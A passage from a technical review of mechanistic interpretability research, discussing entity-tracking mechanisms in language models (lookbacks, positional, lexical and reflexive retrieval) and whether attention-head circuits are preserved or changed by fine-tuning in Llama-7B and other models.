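Prakash and colleagues studied short stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must report what one of them believes a container holds. If that character didn't fill the container and couldn't see the other character fill it, the right answer is "unknown". They analysed instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, using 80 samples that the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B.

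On their account, the model uses two lookbacks to answer what Carla believes the cup contains. In the first, the address at "coffee" is made up of the order indices of Carla and the cup, and the payload is the drink's index, "second drink". The question supplies a matching pointer, so the last token receives "second drink". In the second lookback, this index is the pointer, and the payload is the word "coffee".

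The main test uses another story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers patched the activation at the last token of this prompt into the original run. When they patched it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation already contained the word. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer".

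"Beer" is the wrong answer in the original story and doesn't occur in the other one. It is the first drink in the original story, so the patched activation must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then used to look up "beer". This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers had predicted that specific wrong answer. Copying the answer from the other story would have produced "tea", and damaging the activation would not consistently produce "beer".

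Further patches located the address and the original reference. Replacing the activations at the two drinks with those from a version of the story told in reverse order switched the answer, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Replacing those at the characters and containers switched it at layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer change together and still match. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags of both the people and the countries, their model's answers recovered for the same reason.

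A third lookback appears when the story says that one character can see what the other does. Patching only the sentence about visibility changed the answer up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch alone changed the answer, but both together did. An experimenter who patched one place at a time could easily conclude that the information had disappeared in those layers.

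The three lookbacks follow the same steps in different layers, so different attention heads must carry them out. A model can therefore use the same mechanism repeatedly without reusing its components, even within one prompt.

### Three signals and one patch

With only two characters, there are few ways to tell an order index from other signals. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* and distinguished three ways of retrieving an answer:

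- Positional retrieval finds the group in a certain place in the list and takes the answer from it. "Positional" here refers to the order of the groups, not to token positions.
- Lexical retrieval finds the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Ann", and takes the item bound to it.
- Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

Reflexive retrieval is indirect, but it helps with a question such as "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea". The activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, which comes later, so a search for "tea" cannot find that activation. But the activation at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can then follow to retrieve the name.

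The researchers separated the three signals with pairs of prompts in which each signal leads to a different answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves (correct answer "tea"). In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves (correct answer "pie"). The researchers then patched the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first.

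| Signal in control | What the patch brings from the second prompt | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "The group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing that changes the answer | tea |

A list of two pairs has only two possible answers, so no single patch on it could separate three signals in this way.

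The patch might have produced "pie" by carrying the word itself instead of a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the first. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod". This is expected if the patch carried a pointer, because the first prompt has no "cod" to retrieve. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", which shows that it can output a word missing from the prompt.

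### Long lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested two of these models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, on all ten of their tasks.

The positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. The lexical and reflexive signals controlled many of the other answers. The reflexive signal was more important when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical signal was more important when it came last. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, which suggests the positional signal was present but imprecise.

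The positional signal weakened in the middle of the list as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Adding filler to the shorter lists to match the length of the longest one didn't reproduce this decline, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

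The 20% figure measures how often the positional signal determines the answer in patched runs where the signals conflict. In an ordinary prompt the signals agree, and when the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer both signals indicated. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model gets the answer right by position.

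To describe how the signals combine, the researchers fitted a score for each group *i* in the list:

*Y*(*i*) = *w*_P · N(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + *w*_L(*l*) · [*i* = *l*] + *w*_R(*r*) · [*i* = *r*]

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups *p*, *l* and *r* respectively. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, whose width σ(*p*) can vary along the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one group. The weights *w* are learned from the data.

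They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers on a task about musicians, using 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*, with 150 patches for each combination. The table compares versions of the formula by how closely their probabilities match the model's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Each score is an average over the three places the answer can take within its group.

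| Signals in the formula | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact positional signal | 0.85 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| No signal (every group equally likely) | 0.50 |
| Positional only, exact | 0.44 |

The 95% agreement thus measures how similar the probabilities are, not the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly. The paper compares it with the 0.44 for an exact positional signal, which represents the earlier view. That comparison overstates the contribution of the lexical and reflexive signals, because most of the gain still comes from information about order. Letting the positional signal spread to neighbouring groups raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76 by itself, and adding the other two signals accounts for the remaining 0.19. Both changes are needed to match the model.

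Zhou's results suggest why retrieval is difficult in the middle of a list. In lists of up to eight facts, the activations for questions about neighbouring facts were closer together later in the list. The more isolated a fact's activation was, the more reliably the added vector retrieved that fact (*R*² = 0.82 within models). Retrieval was best for the first fact, declined towards the middle and, in most lists, recovered slightly at the end.

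### The mix depends on the model and the prompt

The nine models in this study all use rotary position embeddings in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the three-way patch on 22 models. Nine of the 22 treat position differently in different layers, and some of these encode position only in layers that attend only to nearby tokens. The positional signal had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that treat position the same way in every layer, while the lexical or reflexive signal had the largest share in the other nine. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

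These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models of 665 million parameters trained with the same settings. Encoding position only in the local layers roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval, from 0.30 to 0.14. Probe accuracy for an item's order also fell from 95% to 83%, though accuracy for the object bound to it was still about 99%. But lexical retrieval was already the most common kind in the small standard model on this task, so positional retrieval doesn't always dominate in a standard architecture.

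The difference also affects performance. The model with position only in the local layers was much better at returning several values at once (81% against 35%), but worse at picking out one of four keys that shared half their words (57% against 85%). Two models could therefore have similar overall scores but retrieve information differently.

The prompt may matter too. In Gemma models, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar blurring between neighbouring boxes when the text describes objects being removed from them. The blurring was much weaker when the prompt began with two worked examples, which suggests that examples can change the mechanism.

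### Consequences for claims of reuse

A mechanism established on two or three entities may be only one of several that the model uses on longer inputs. If tags from one task control the answers in another when each prompt contains two pairs, then the two tasks can share an order index. But with 20 pairs, one task might depend mostly on lexical retrieval and the other on reflexive retrieval.

The balance of signals will also differ between a task that asks what Tim loves and one that asks who loves tea, because the answer comes last in its group in one task and first in the other. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of the tasks' subject matter. A fair comparison uses the same number of groups in both tasks, puts the answer in the same place within its group, and applies the three-way patch at the beginning, middle and end of the list.

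Like the tests for binding identifiers, the patch identifies signals but not the heads that read them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gets closer to the components. It finds separate subspaces for order and for the queried word in the space where attention compares queries with keys. Researchers have also found heads that carry position information in Llama-7B, using lists of seven boxes, but this doesn't rule out that other heads retrieve the same answer lexically.

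## Checking a circuit after fine-tuning: entity tracking in Llama-7B

The attention heads known to carry position information in lists of seven boxes come from a study of fine-tuning. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found the circuit that Llama-7B uses to recall what a box contains, then tested whether the same heads still did this in three models fine-tuned from it. (Prakash later led the study of lookbacks.) This is an early result on models from 2023, but the sequence of tests suits any claim that a circuit has survived further training:

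1. Find the circuit in the base model and discard the heads it doesn't need.
2. Run exactly the same heads in each fine-tuned model, with all other heads ablated.
3. Work out what each group of heads does in the base model, and check whether it does the same in the fine-tuned ones.
4. Search for the circuit again in the fine-tuned models and compare it with the original.
5. Patch activations from a fine-tuned model into the base model to find which step improved.

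### The task and the four models

Like those of Dai and colleagues, the prompts list seven objects and their boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the", which the model must complete. Prakash and colleagues adapted the prompts from a harder task in which objects also move between boxes, but in this version the objects stay where they are.

They also reversed the word order in the list, putting each object before its box. Otherwise, the list would include "Box F contains the apple", and induction heads could supply the answer by continuing the phrase.

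Llama-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads. Its three descendants differ in their training:

- Vicuna-7B learned from conversations that users had shared.
- Goat-7B learned from synthetic arithmetic problems through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update to them.
- FLoat-7B learned from the same arithmetic problems, but its training could change all the weights.

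On 500 prompts, Llama-7B had an accuracy of 0.66 and Vicuna 0.67, while Goat and FLoat reached 0.82. Picking one of the seven objects at random would give 0.14. Arithmetic training had apparently improved entity tracking, which has no obvious connection to arithmetic. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

### Finding the circuit and pruning it

Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the answer by path patching, using 300 prompts. The altered prompts had a different question, different letters and different objects. If *p* is the probability of the right object in the normal run and *p′* its probability after patching a path from the altered run, the path's score is

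(*p′* − *p*) / *p*

The most negative scores mark the paths that matter most. The search found four groups of heads.

| Group | Heads before and after pruning | Where the heads act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5, 5 | The box's letter in the list | Collect information from the part of the list that mentions the box |
| Position detectors | 25, 20 | The same letter in the final phrase | Attend to the letter in the list and pick up the object's position |
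| Position transmitters | 10, 7 | The last token | Attend to the letter in the final phrase and pass the position on |
| Value fetchers | 50, 40 | The last token | Attend to the object and copy it into the prediction |

The value fetchers are mover heads, and the position transmitters direct them by changing their queries. The other two groups pass information forward through the values that later heads read. Much as in the lookback mechanism, the model first computes the object's position and then copies the object from the object's token, without passing it through the box's letter.

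A separate test supported this route. The researchers stopped every head at the last token from attending to a chosen earlier token, then lifted the block one layer at a time. The last token had to attend to the box's letter in the early layers and to the object in the later ones. Blocking a randomly chosen token had no effect.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep, so the researchers chose the initial 90 by hand. They then removed redundant heads. To allow for backup heads, they measured each head's contribution after also removing some of its neighbours. For a head *v*, a set *K* of other heads from its group, and the accuracy *F* of the circuit *C*, the contribution is

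[*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)] / *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)

They chose *K* by ranking the other heads in the group by how much *v* matters when that head is removed, and taking at most the top 30%. They then dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. The procedure keeps only heads that help with the task, so the circuit excludes by design any that work against the right answer.

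Each of the 72 entries is a head at a particular token position, and one head can appear in several groups. Head 11.23, for instance, is a structure reader, a position detector and a position transmitter. The list contains 67 different heads, or about 7% of the model's 1,024.

### Running the unchanged circuit in the fine-tuned models

To test the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it and left all MLP blocks intact. They repeated the test with the same heads in the three fine-tuned models. The random circuits have the same number of heads as the circuit at each token position, and their scores are averages over ten draws.

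| | Llama-7B | Vicuna | Goat | FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full model | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of the Llama-7B circuit | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy of random circuits | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Faithfulness of the Llama-7B circuit | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

For Goat, faithfulness is 0.73 / 0.82 = 0.89. With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so Vicuna's small shortfall could be noise. The shortfalls for Goat (9 points) and FLoat (10 points) are too large to be noise.

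The faithfulness scores for Goat and FLoat look high partly because most of their accuracy was there before fine-tuning. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement that the original heads reproduce:

Goat: (0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.44

FLoat: (0.72 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.38

These shares are rough because each divides one small difference by another, but they suggest that more than half of the improvement depends on heads outside the original circuit. Anyone explaining why fine-tuning helped should therefore report this share alongside faithfulness.

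The random circuits are an easy control to beat. They score below the 0.14 expected from picking a listed object at random, so the model no longer reliably names objects from the list. A circuit from another task that involves copying would have been a harder control.

### Finding out what the heads carry

After fine-tuning, a circuit could contain the same heads even if those heads have taken on new functions. Prakash and colleagues checked for this with desiderata-based component masking, which finds the components that carry a specified kind of information.

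Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, introduced the method. A desideratum is a requirement that the components must meet, expressed as a set of examples. Each example has an original prompt, an alternative prompt, and the target answer that the model should give on the original prompt if the right components receive their activations from the alternative one. The method then learns a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each component and replaces its activation with

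*w* · *v* + (1 − *w*) · *v′*

Here *v* is the activation in the current run and *v′* the one from the alternative prompt. Training raises the logit of the target answer, while a penalty keeps the number of patched components small. At the end, the method rounds each weight to 0 (patch) or 1 (leave alone). Because it trains all the weights together, it can find components that have an effect only in combination, which patching one at a time would miss.

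The examples used to find a circuit must rule out other explanations of what its components do. Davies and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value in simple arithmetic. When they required only that a new value change the answer, the method selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished result. Patching these blocks produced the alternative prompt's answer in 93% of tests.

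But the ten MLP blocks failed a second requirement. Patching the retrieval components should not change the answer if the alternative prompt differs only in the operation, such as subtraction instead of addition. With these blocks, the model kept its original answer in only 11% of tests. Training on both requirements selected nine attention heads and one MLP block, which scored 84% and 82% on the two requirements. They also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training examples.

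For entity tracking, Prakash and colleagues used three kinds of counterfactual. In the original prompt of their example, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the alternative prompt, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C.

| Information tested | Box in the alternative question | Answer to the original prompt if the heads carry it |
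|---|---|---|
| Object | B | cup |
| Label | Y | pot |
| Position | C | cross |

The position test predicts "cross" because the computer is third in the alternative list and the cross is third in the original. As with "beer" in the lookback study, the predicted word isn't in the prompt that supplies the activations. In the label test, Box Y isn't in the alternative list, so the heads can pass on its letter but not the position of its object.

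The researchers trained a separate mask for each group and each kind of information, using 1,000 examples. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this ten times. All 40 value fetchers carried information about the object. The masks for position selected 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors. The structure readers responded to none of the tests, so their name is based only on where they attend.

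Further tests on the position transmitters suggest that "position" means order in the list. Patching gave the expected object in 34–38% of cases when the alternative prompt had filler text at the start or end, or extra words between an object and its box. The rate fell to 25% when the researchers added an extra object and box at the start but expected the model to leave them out of its count, and to 18% when the relevant sentence said the object was not in the box. The researchers speculate that the model counts pairs from the start and also tracks how each object relates to its box. Later evidence that the index counts facts fits this account, though Prakash and colleagues left open the connection with binding identifiers.

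When the researchers repeated the tests in the fine-tuned models, each group of heads carried the same kind of information as in Llama-7B. The position detectors and transmitters worked about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat. The value fetchers improved in all three models, by up to 20% in Goat. These results are stronger evidence of preservation than the faithfulness scores alone, because the position test would have failed if the heads had switched to carrying the label or the object.

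### Searching again in Goat and FLoat

Prakash and colleagues also searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic-trained models. They found 175 heads in each, in the same four groups, compared with 72 in Llama-7B.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat | Shared with Llama-7B | FLoat | Shared with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
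| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

The researchers describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. Each contains 54 of the original's 72 heads in the same groups, for an overlap coefficient of 0.75 and a Jaccard index of 0.28. Random circuits of these sizes would share about four heads, so the overlap is clearly not due to chance, but a quarter of the original entries are missing, including about a third of the value fetchers.

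Some of the missing heads have only changed groups. Five of Llama-7B's value fetchers (14.13, 15.13, 15.18, 18.3 and 18.28) appear among Goat's position transmitters, which act at the same token as the value fetchers. Their function may have changed, or they may both copy the object and steer other heads, so that a small shift in the scores moves them between groups. In FLoat, four of the five are still value fetchers.

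The researchers concluded from the difference in size that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. But the final sizes depend heavily on how many heads they chose to start the search with, which was 90 in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat and FLoat. Pruning removed only 20% of the heads in Llama-7B and 12.5% in Goat and FLoat. A fair comparison would start with 200 heads in all the models.

The researchers' own results suggest that at least some of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. They ran each new circuit in all four models:

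| Circuit | Llama-7B | Vicuna | Goat | FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in Goat | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Found in FLoat | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In unmodified Llama-7B, Goat's circuit scores 0.77, higher than both Llama-7B's own circuit and the full model (0.66 each). The researchers suggest that ablating the remaining heads removes some that make the right answer less likely. This can explain why a circuit beats the full model, but not why Goat's circuit beats Llama-7B's smaller one, which leaves even fewer heads running. The most likely reason is that the extra heads in Goat's circuit already help with entity tracking in Llama-7B, and that the search for Llama-7B's circuit stopped too early to include them.

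Fine-tuning may also have helped partly by reducing interference from heads outside the circuit. Llama-7B is 16 points behind Goat when the full models run, but 4 points behind when only Goat's circuit runs. If the other heads account for most of the gap, fine-tuning may have made them less harmful. FLoat's circuit gives this idea much less support, since Llama-7B remains 13 points behind when only those heads run.

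Even the larger circuits leave out heads that can evidently supply the object, at least as backups. When the researchers ablated all 68 value fetchers in FLoat, the full model's accuracy was 0.51, while the circuit's fell to 0.08. Ablating the value fetchers left accuracy at 0.41 in Goat and 0.19 in Llama-7B, which had 40 of them.

### Where the improvement arises

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find the step that fine-tuning had improved. It runs two models on the same prompt, rather than one model on two prompts, and replaces a component's activation in one model with that of the corresponding component in the other. This works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, which fine-tuning could have prevented.

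The researchers patched each group's outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially, but by less. They concluded that the fine-tuned models transmit better position information and fetch a better representation of the object.

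The value-fetcher result is limited evidence about the cause because these heads come last in the circuit. If Goat has found the right object, its value fetchers' outputs contain that object, and patching them into Llama-7B gives it the answer. The result could be the same even if fine-tuning had changed only the position detectors.

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the general problem that a patch on a later component overwrites whatever earlier components send through it. If one component feeds another and fine-tuning improves only the first, patching either one can recover the whole gain, so adding the two results would count the same improvement twice.

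The position transmitters provide better evidence because most of them carry the object's position rather than the object itself. Their outputs could help only if Llama-7B's own value fetchers used the improved signal, so part of the improvement must arise at the position transmitters or earlier.

Patching weights instead of activations would separate these possibilities. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base model while keeping the prompt fixed. On a task that requires answers in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed more to neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly gather and route a signal that originates in the neurons. For entity tracking, the same test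 would involve copying only the value fetchers' weights from Goat into Llama-7B. If accuracy barely rose, the improvement would come mainly from weights elsewhere in the model.

The experiment also patched activations in only one direction, from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. It showed that these activations are sufficient to improve Llama-7B, but not that Goat and FLoat depend on them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested both directions by patching the stored keys and values that a model reuses as it generates text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step even when told not to. Patching the fine-tuned model's keys and values into the base model produced this behaviour, but patching the base model's into the fine-tuned model didn't remove it. Patching activations from Llama-7B into Goat would show whether Goat can keep its higher accuracy without the fine-tuned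 activations.

### Changes in the MLP blocks

All the circuits consist of attention heads, and every test of faithfulness left the MLP blocks intact. When the 72 original heads run in Goat, they use Goat's MLP blocks, so the rise from 0.66 to 0.73 could come from changes in the heads, the MLP blocks, or both. Cross-model patching doesn't separate these explanations either, because the output of a head in Goat already reflects the effects of earlier MLP blocks.

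In other cases, MLP blocks account for much of what fine-tuning changes. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, separately on school maths problems, general-knowledge questions and biomedical questions, then patched activations into the base model. In every run, three to five of the top five components were MLP blocks. On the maths problems, patching all the attention heads but no MLP blocks recovered 73.5% of the gain from fine-tuning. The gain was measured as the rise in the probability of the reference answer, including where it stops, so the percentage can't be applied to naming an object in a box. Still, the result shows that an analysis of heads alone can miss a sizeable part of a change.

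Individual neurons may also change more than heads do. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared circuits of 200 neurons in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, on three tasks. The two versions shared between 8% and 29% of the neurons, although the circuits stayed concentrated in the same layers. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. That may be too strong, because Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits also differ greatly between examples of the same task in a single model. Repeating the search within the base model would show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

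### How far the improvement extends

The gain from arithmetic training may be specific to this version of the task. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama-7B and FLoat on the original boxes task, with two worked examples in each prompt. For boxes whose contents never changed, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama-7B 97.9%. When the contents changed, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama-7B 4.3%, and neither beat a random baseline.

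In the original task, the model has to list the contents of every box, and the wording of the list matches that of the answer. Copying is therefore much easier for boxes whose contents never change, and the two studies don't contradict each other. But FLoat's advantage disappears under these conditions, so its 16-point gain is not evidence of a general improvement in entity tracking. Kim and colleagues also compared three other pairs of models with and without extra maths training and found no consistent benefit, but extra training on code did help.

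The claim that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms is based on evidence from one task and one family of models, and the enhancement is clearest in a version of the task with a particular word order. Prakash and colleagues write that more tasks and models are needed to show whether the pattern is typical.

### Three readings of "preserved"

Saying that fine-tuning preserves a circuit can mean that the same heads still suffice for the behaviour, that the fine-tuned model uses no other heads for it, or that the model still performs the same steps. Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own test. For example, a fine-tuned model might use new heads for most of its answers even though the old heads can still produce the behaviour when isolated.

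With all other heads ablated, Llama-7B's circuit retains almost all of Vicuna's accuracy and nearly nine-tenths of Goat's and FLoat's. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of test to connections, by finding a circuit in the base or instruction-tuned version of a model and measuring its faithfulness in the other version. The paper adds this test because the two versions can share many connections without using them in the same way.

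Goat and FLoat need heads outside the Llama-7B circuit to reach their full accuracy. Llama-7B itself probably uses other heads too, since the full model can still find some objects without the circuit's value fetchers. The conference abstract of *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* refers to "the same circuit", but the paper's own phrase, "primarily the same circuit", fits these results better.

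A high faithfulness score for a newly found circuit is not evidence for this reading. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits separately in a base model and in a version fine-tuned on science questions. Each circuit was fully faithful in its own model, but the fine-tuned model's circuit contained only about 52% of the base circuit's heads. Each circuit included roughly half of all the heads, so chance alone would give an overlap of 46%.

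**The same steps are performed.** The counterfactual tests provide good evidence of this for three of the four groups. In all four models, the position detectors and transmitters carry the object's place in the list, and the value fetchers carry the object. The researchers could not establish a function for the structure readers even in Llama-7B, so there is nothing to compare after fine-tuning. The steps the MLP blocks perform are unknown in all four models.

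## When fine-tuning changes the circuit

Most of Llama-7B's entity-tracking circuit survived fine-tuning, but the base model could already do the task, and the extra training did not involve the boxes used in that task. Studies under other conditions found larger changes. These studies differ in the base model's initial skill, the training method, the amount of training, and the unit the researchers compared, so identifying which of these caused the larger changes takes some care.

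### Thin wrappers over old abilities

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning leaves old computations in place comes from small models whose abilities the researchers knew in advance. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built some of their models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into transformer weights. They trained others from scratch on strings from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

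In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model that was good at counting *a*'s to count *b*'s. They varied how many of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. On those strings, a model can get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one. They call a small addition like this a wrapper, because the old computation still runs and the new part only transforms its result.

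They tested for wrappers in several ways. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*'s and damaged the ability to count *b*'s. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could usually still read the number of *a*'s from the model's layers. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to count *a*'s again. Models often trained to count *b*'s during pretraining recovered the ability to count *a*'s within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those rarely trained to do so took about 3,000. A control model that learned to count *a*'s by ordinary fine-tuning took about 4,500.

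The deletion test is the most convincing because removing a few neurons is unlikely to create a counting mechanism that wasn't there. Further training could rebuild an ability instead of uncovering it, and 3,000 steps is not far below 4,500.

Fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a wrapper. When the learning rate was ten times higher, the probe became less accurate in models that had rarely counted *b*'s before fine-tuning. In the compiled models, attention stayed on the *a*'s in most conditions, but changed when the learning rate was high and the fine-tuning strings offered no shortcut. A model that can't solve the new task by adjusting an old result has to change more of its computation.

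Jain and colleagues also trained models to write short stories, then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists fairly often, so their quick recovery proves little. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining, both of which wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% of its stories (44% at the lower learning rate) and the control in 31%.

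These experiments show that an ability can remain recoverable after a model stops displaying it, but they do not show that the circuit behind it is preserved.

### Tasks the base model does badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies had found circuits preserved through fine-tuning because their models could already do the tasks well. (This is a different group from the one that traced the IOI circuit.) They chose mathematical tasks that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, did poorly. LoRA fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 16% to 93% at continuing number sequences, and from 19% to 93% at finding least common multiples.

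The researchers saved checkpoints during training and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each one, keeping the top 5% of connections. To measure how much the circuits changed, they defined a rate that works for either nodes (heads and MLP blocks) or edges (the connections between them):

Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ (number changed from checkpoint *t* to *t* + 1) / (number in the first circuit)

The sum runs over the *n* transitions between checkpoints. In the three highlighted tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers. Edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

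Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under two other methods that train few parameters, and in two larger models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. IA3, the method that trains the fewest parameters, changed the circuit least, and the largest model's circuit changed most.

The circuits reproduced most of Pythia's behaviour before fine-tuning, with faithfulness of 78% on addition and subtraction and above 80% on the other main tasks. But a circuit can faithfully reproduce a model's wrong answers, so high faithfulness doesn't mean that Pythia had a working mechanism for these tasks. When the base model mostly fails, there may be no successful computation for fine-tuning to preserve.

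### Why nodes can stay while edges change

Suppose a circuit has two early heads, A and B, and two late heads, C and D. Before fine-tuning, C reads from A and D reads from B. Afterwards, C reads from B and D reads from A. The circuit contains the same four heads, so the Jaccard index for nodes is 1. But none of the original connections remain, so the index for edges is 0.

Fine-tuning can change the circuit without removing any head. Later heads read earlier outputs from the residual stream, so a small change to a head's query, key or value weights can alter which of those outputs affect it. The connection between two heads has no weights of its own, so a "new edge" is an existing path that has become important enough to be included in the circuit.

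Counting nodes is also a lenient test, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges among roughly 160 nodes. A circuit with 5% of those edges has about 1,600, or about 20 per node, since each edge connects two nodes. If fine-tuning replaced half of the circuit's edges at random, a node with ten edges would lose them all about once in a thousand cases (0.5¹⁰), so almost all the nodes would appear to be preserved.

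Edge counts have the opposite weakness. Many edges score close to the cut-off, so small changes can move them in and out of the circuit. The rate used by Wang and colleagues counts an edge twice if it leaves and later returns, so it measures turnover rather than the difference between the first and last circuits.

Some evidence suggests that the edge changes matter for learning. Wang and colleagues gave the five layers with the most edge changes a larger share of LoRA's trainable parameters. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random. On the other tasks the advantage was smaller, often one to three points. Because the method needs the circuit from after fine-tuning, it is better at explaining where learning happened than at predicting it.

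### Initial skill and the type of component

The contrast with entity tracking could come from the difficulty of the tasks or from counting edges instead of heads. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, help separate the two because they apply one measure to tasks with different starting accuracies. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and defined circuit distance as

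CD = Σ |*I*(*e*) before − *I*(*e*) after|

Here *I*(*e*) is the causal effect of edge *e*, estimated by patching, and the sum covers all edges. The components are single weight matrices, such as a query matrix, so the map is finer than one whose components are whole heads.

Circuits for tasks the model had already mastered changed less, which supports the explanation that initial skill makes preservation more likely. But even these circuits changed substantially. Fine-tuning replaced many critical components of the circuit for a gendered-pronoun task, where initial accuracy was above 85%, and large changes also occurred in tests with 100% initial accuracy.

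Circuit distance is also limited, because it increases even when fine-tuning strengthens every edge in a circuit by the same proportion and leaves the layout unchanged. In the entity-tracking study's terms, that change would be enhancement of an existing mechanism.

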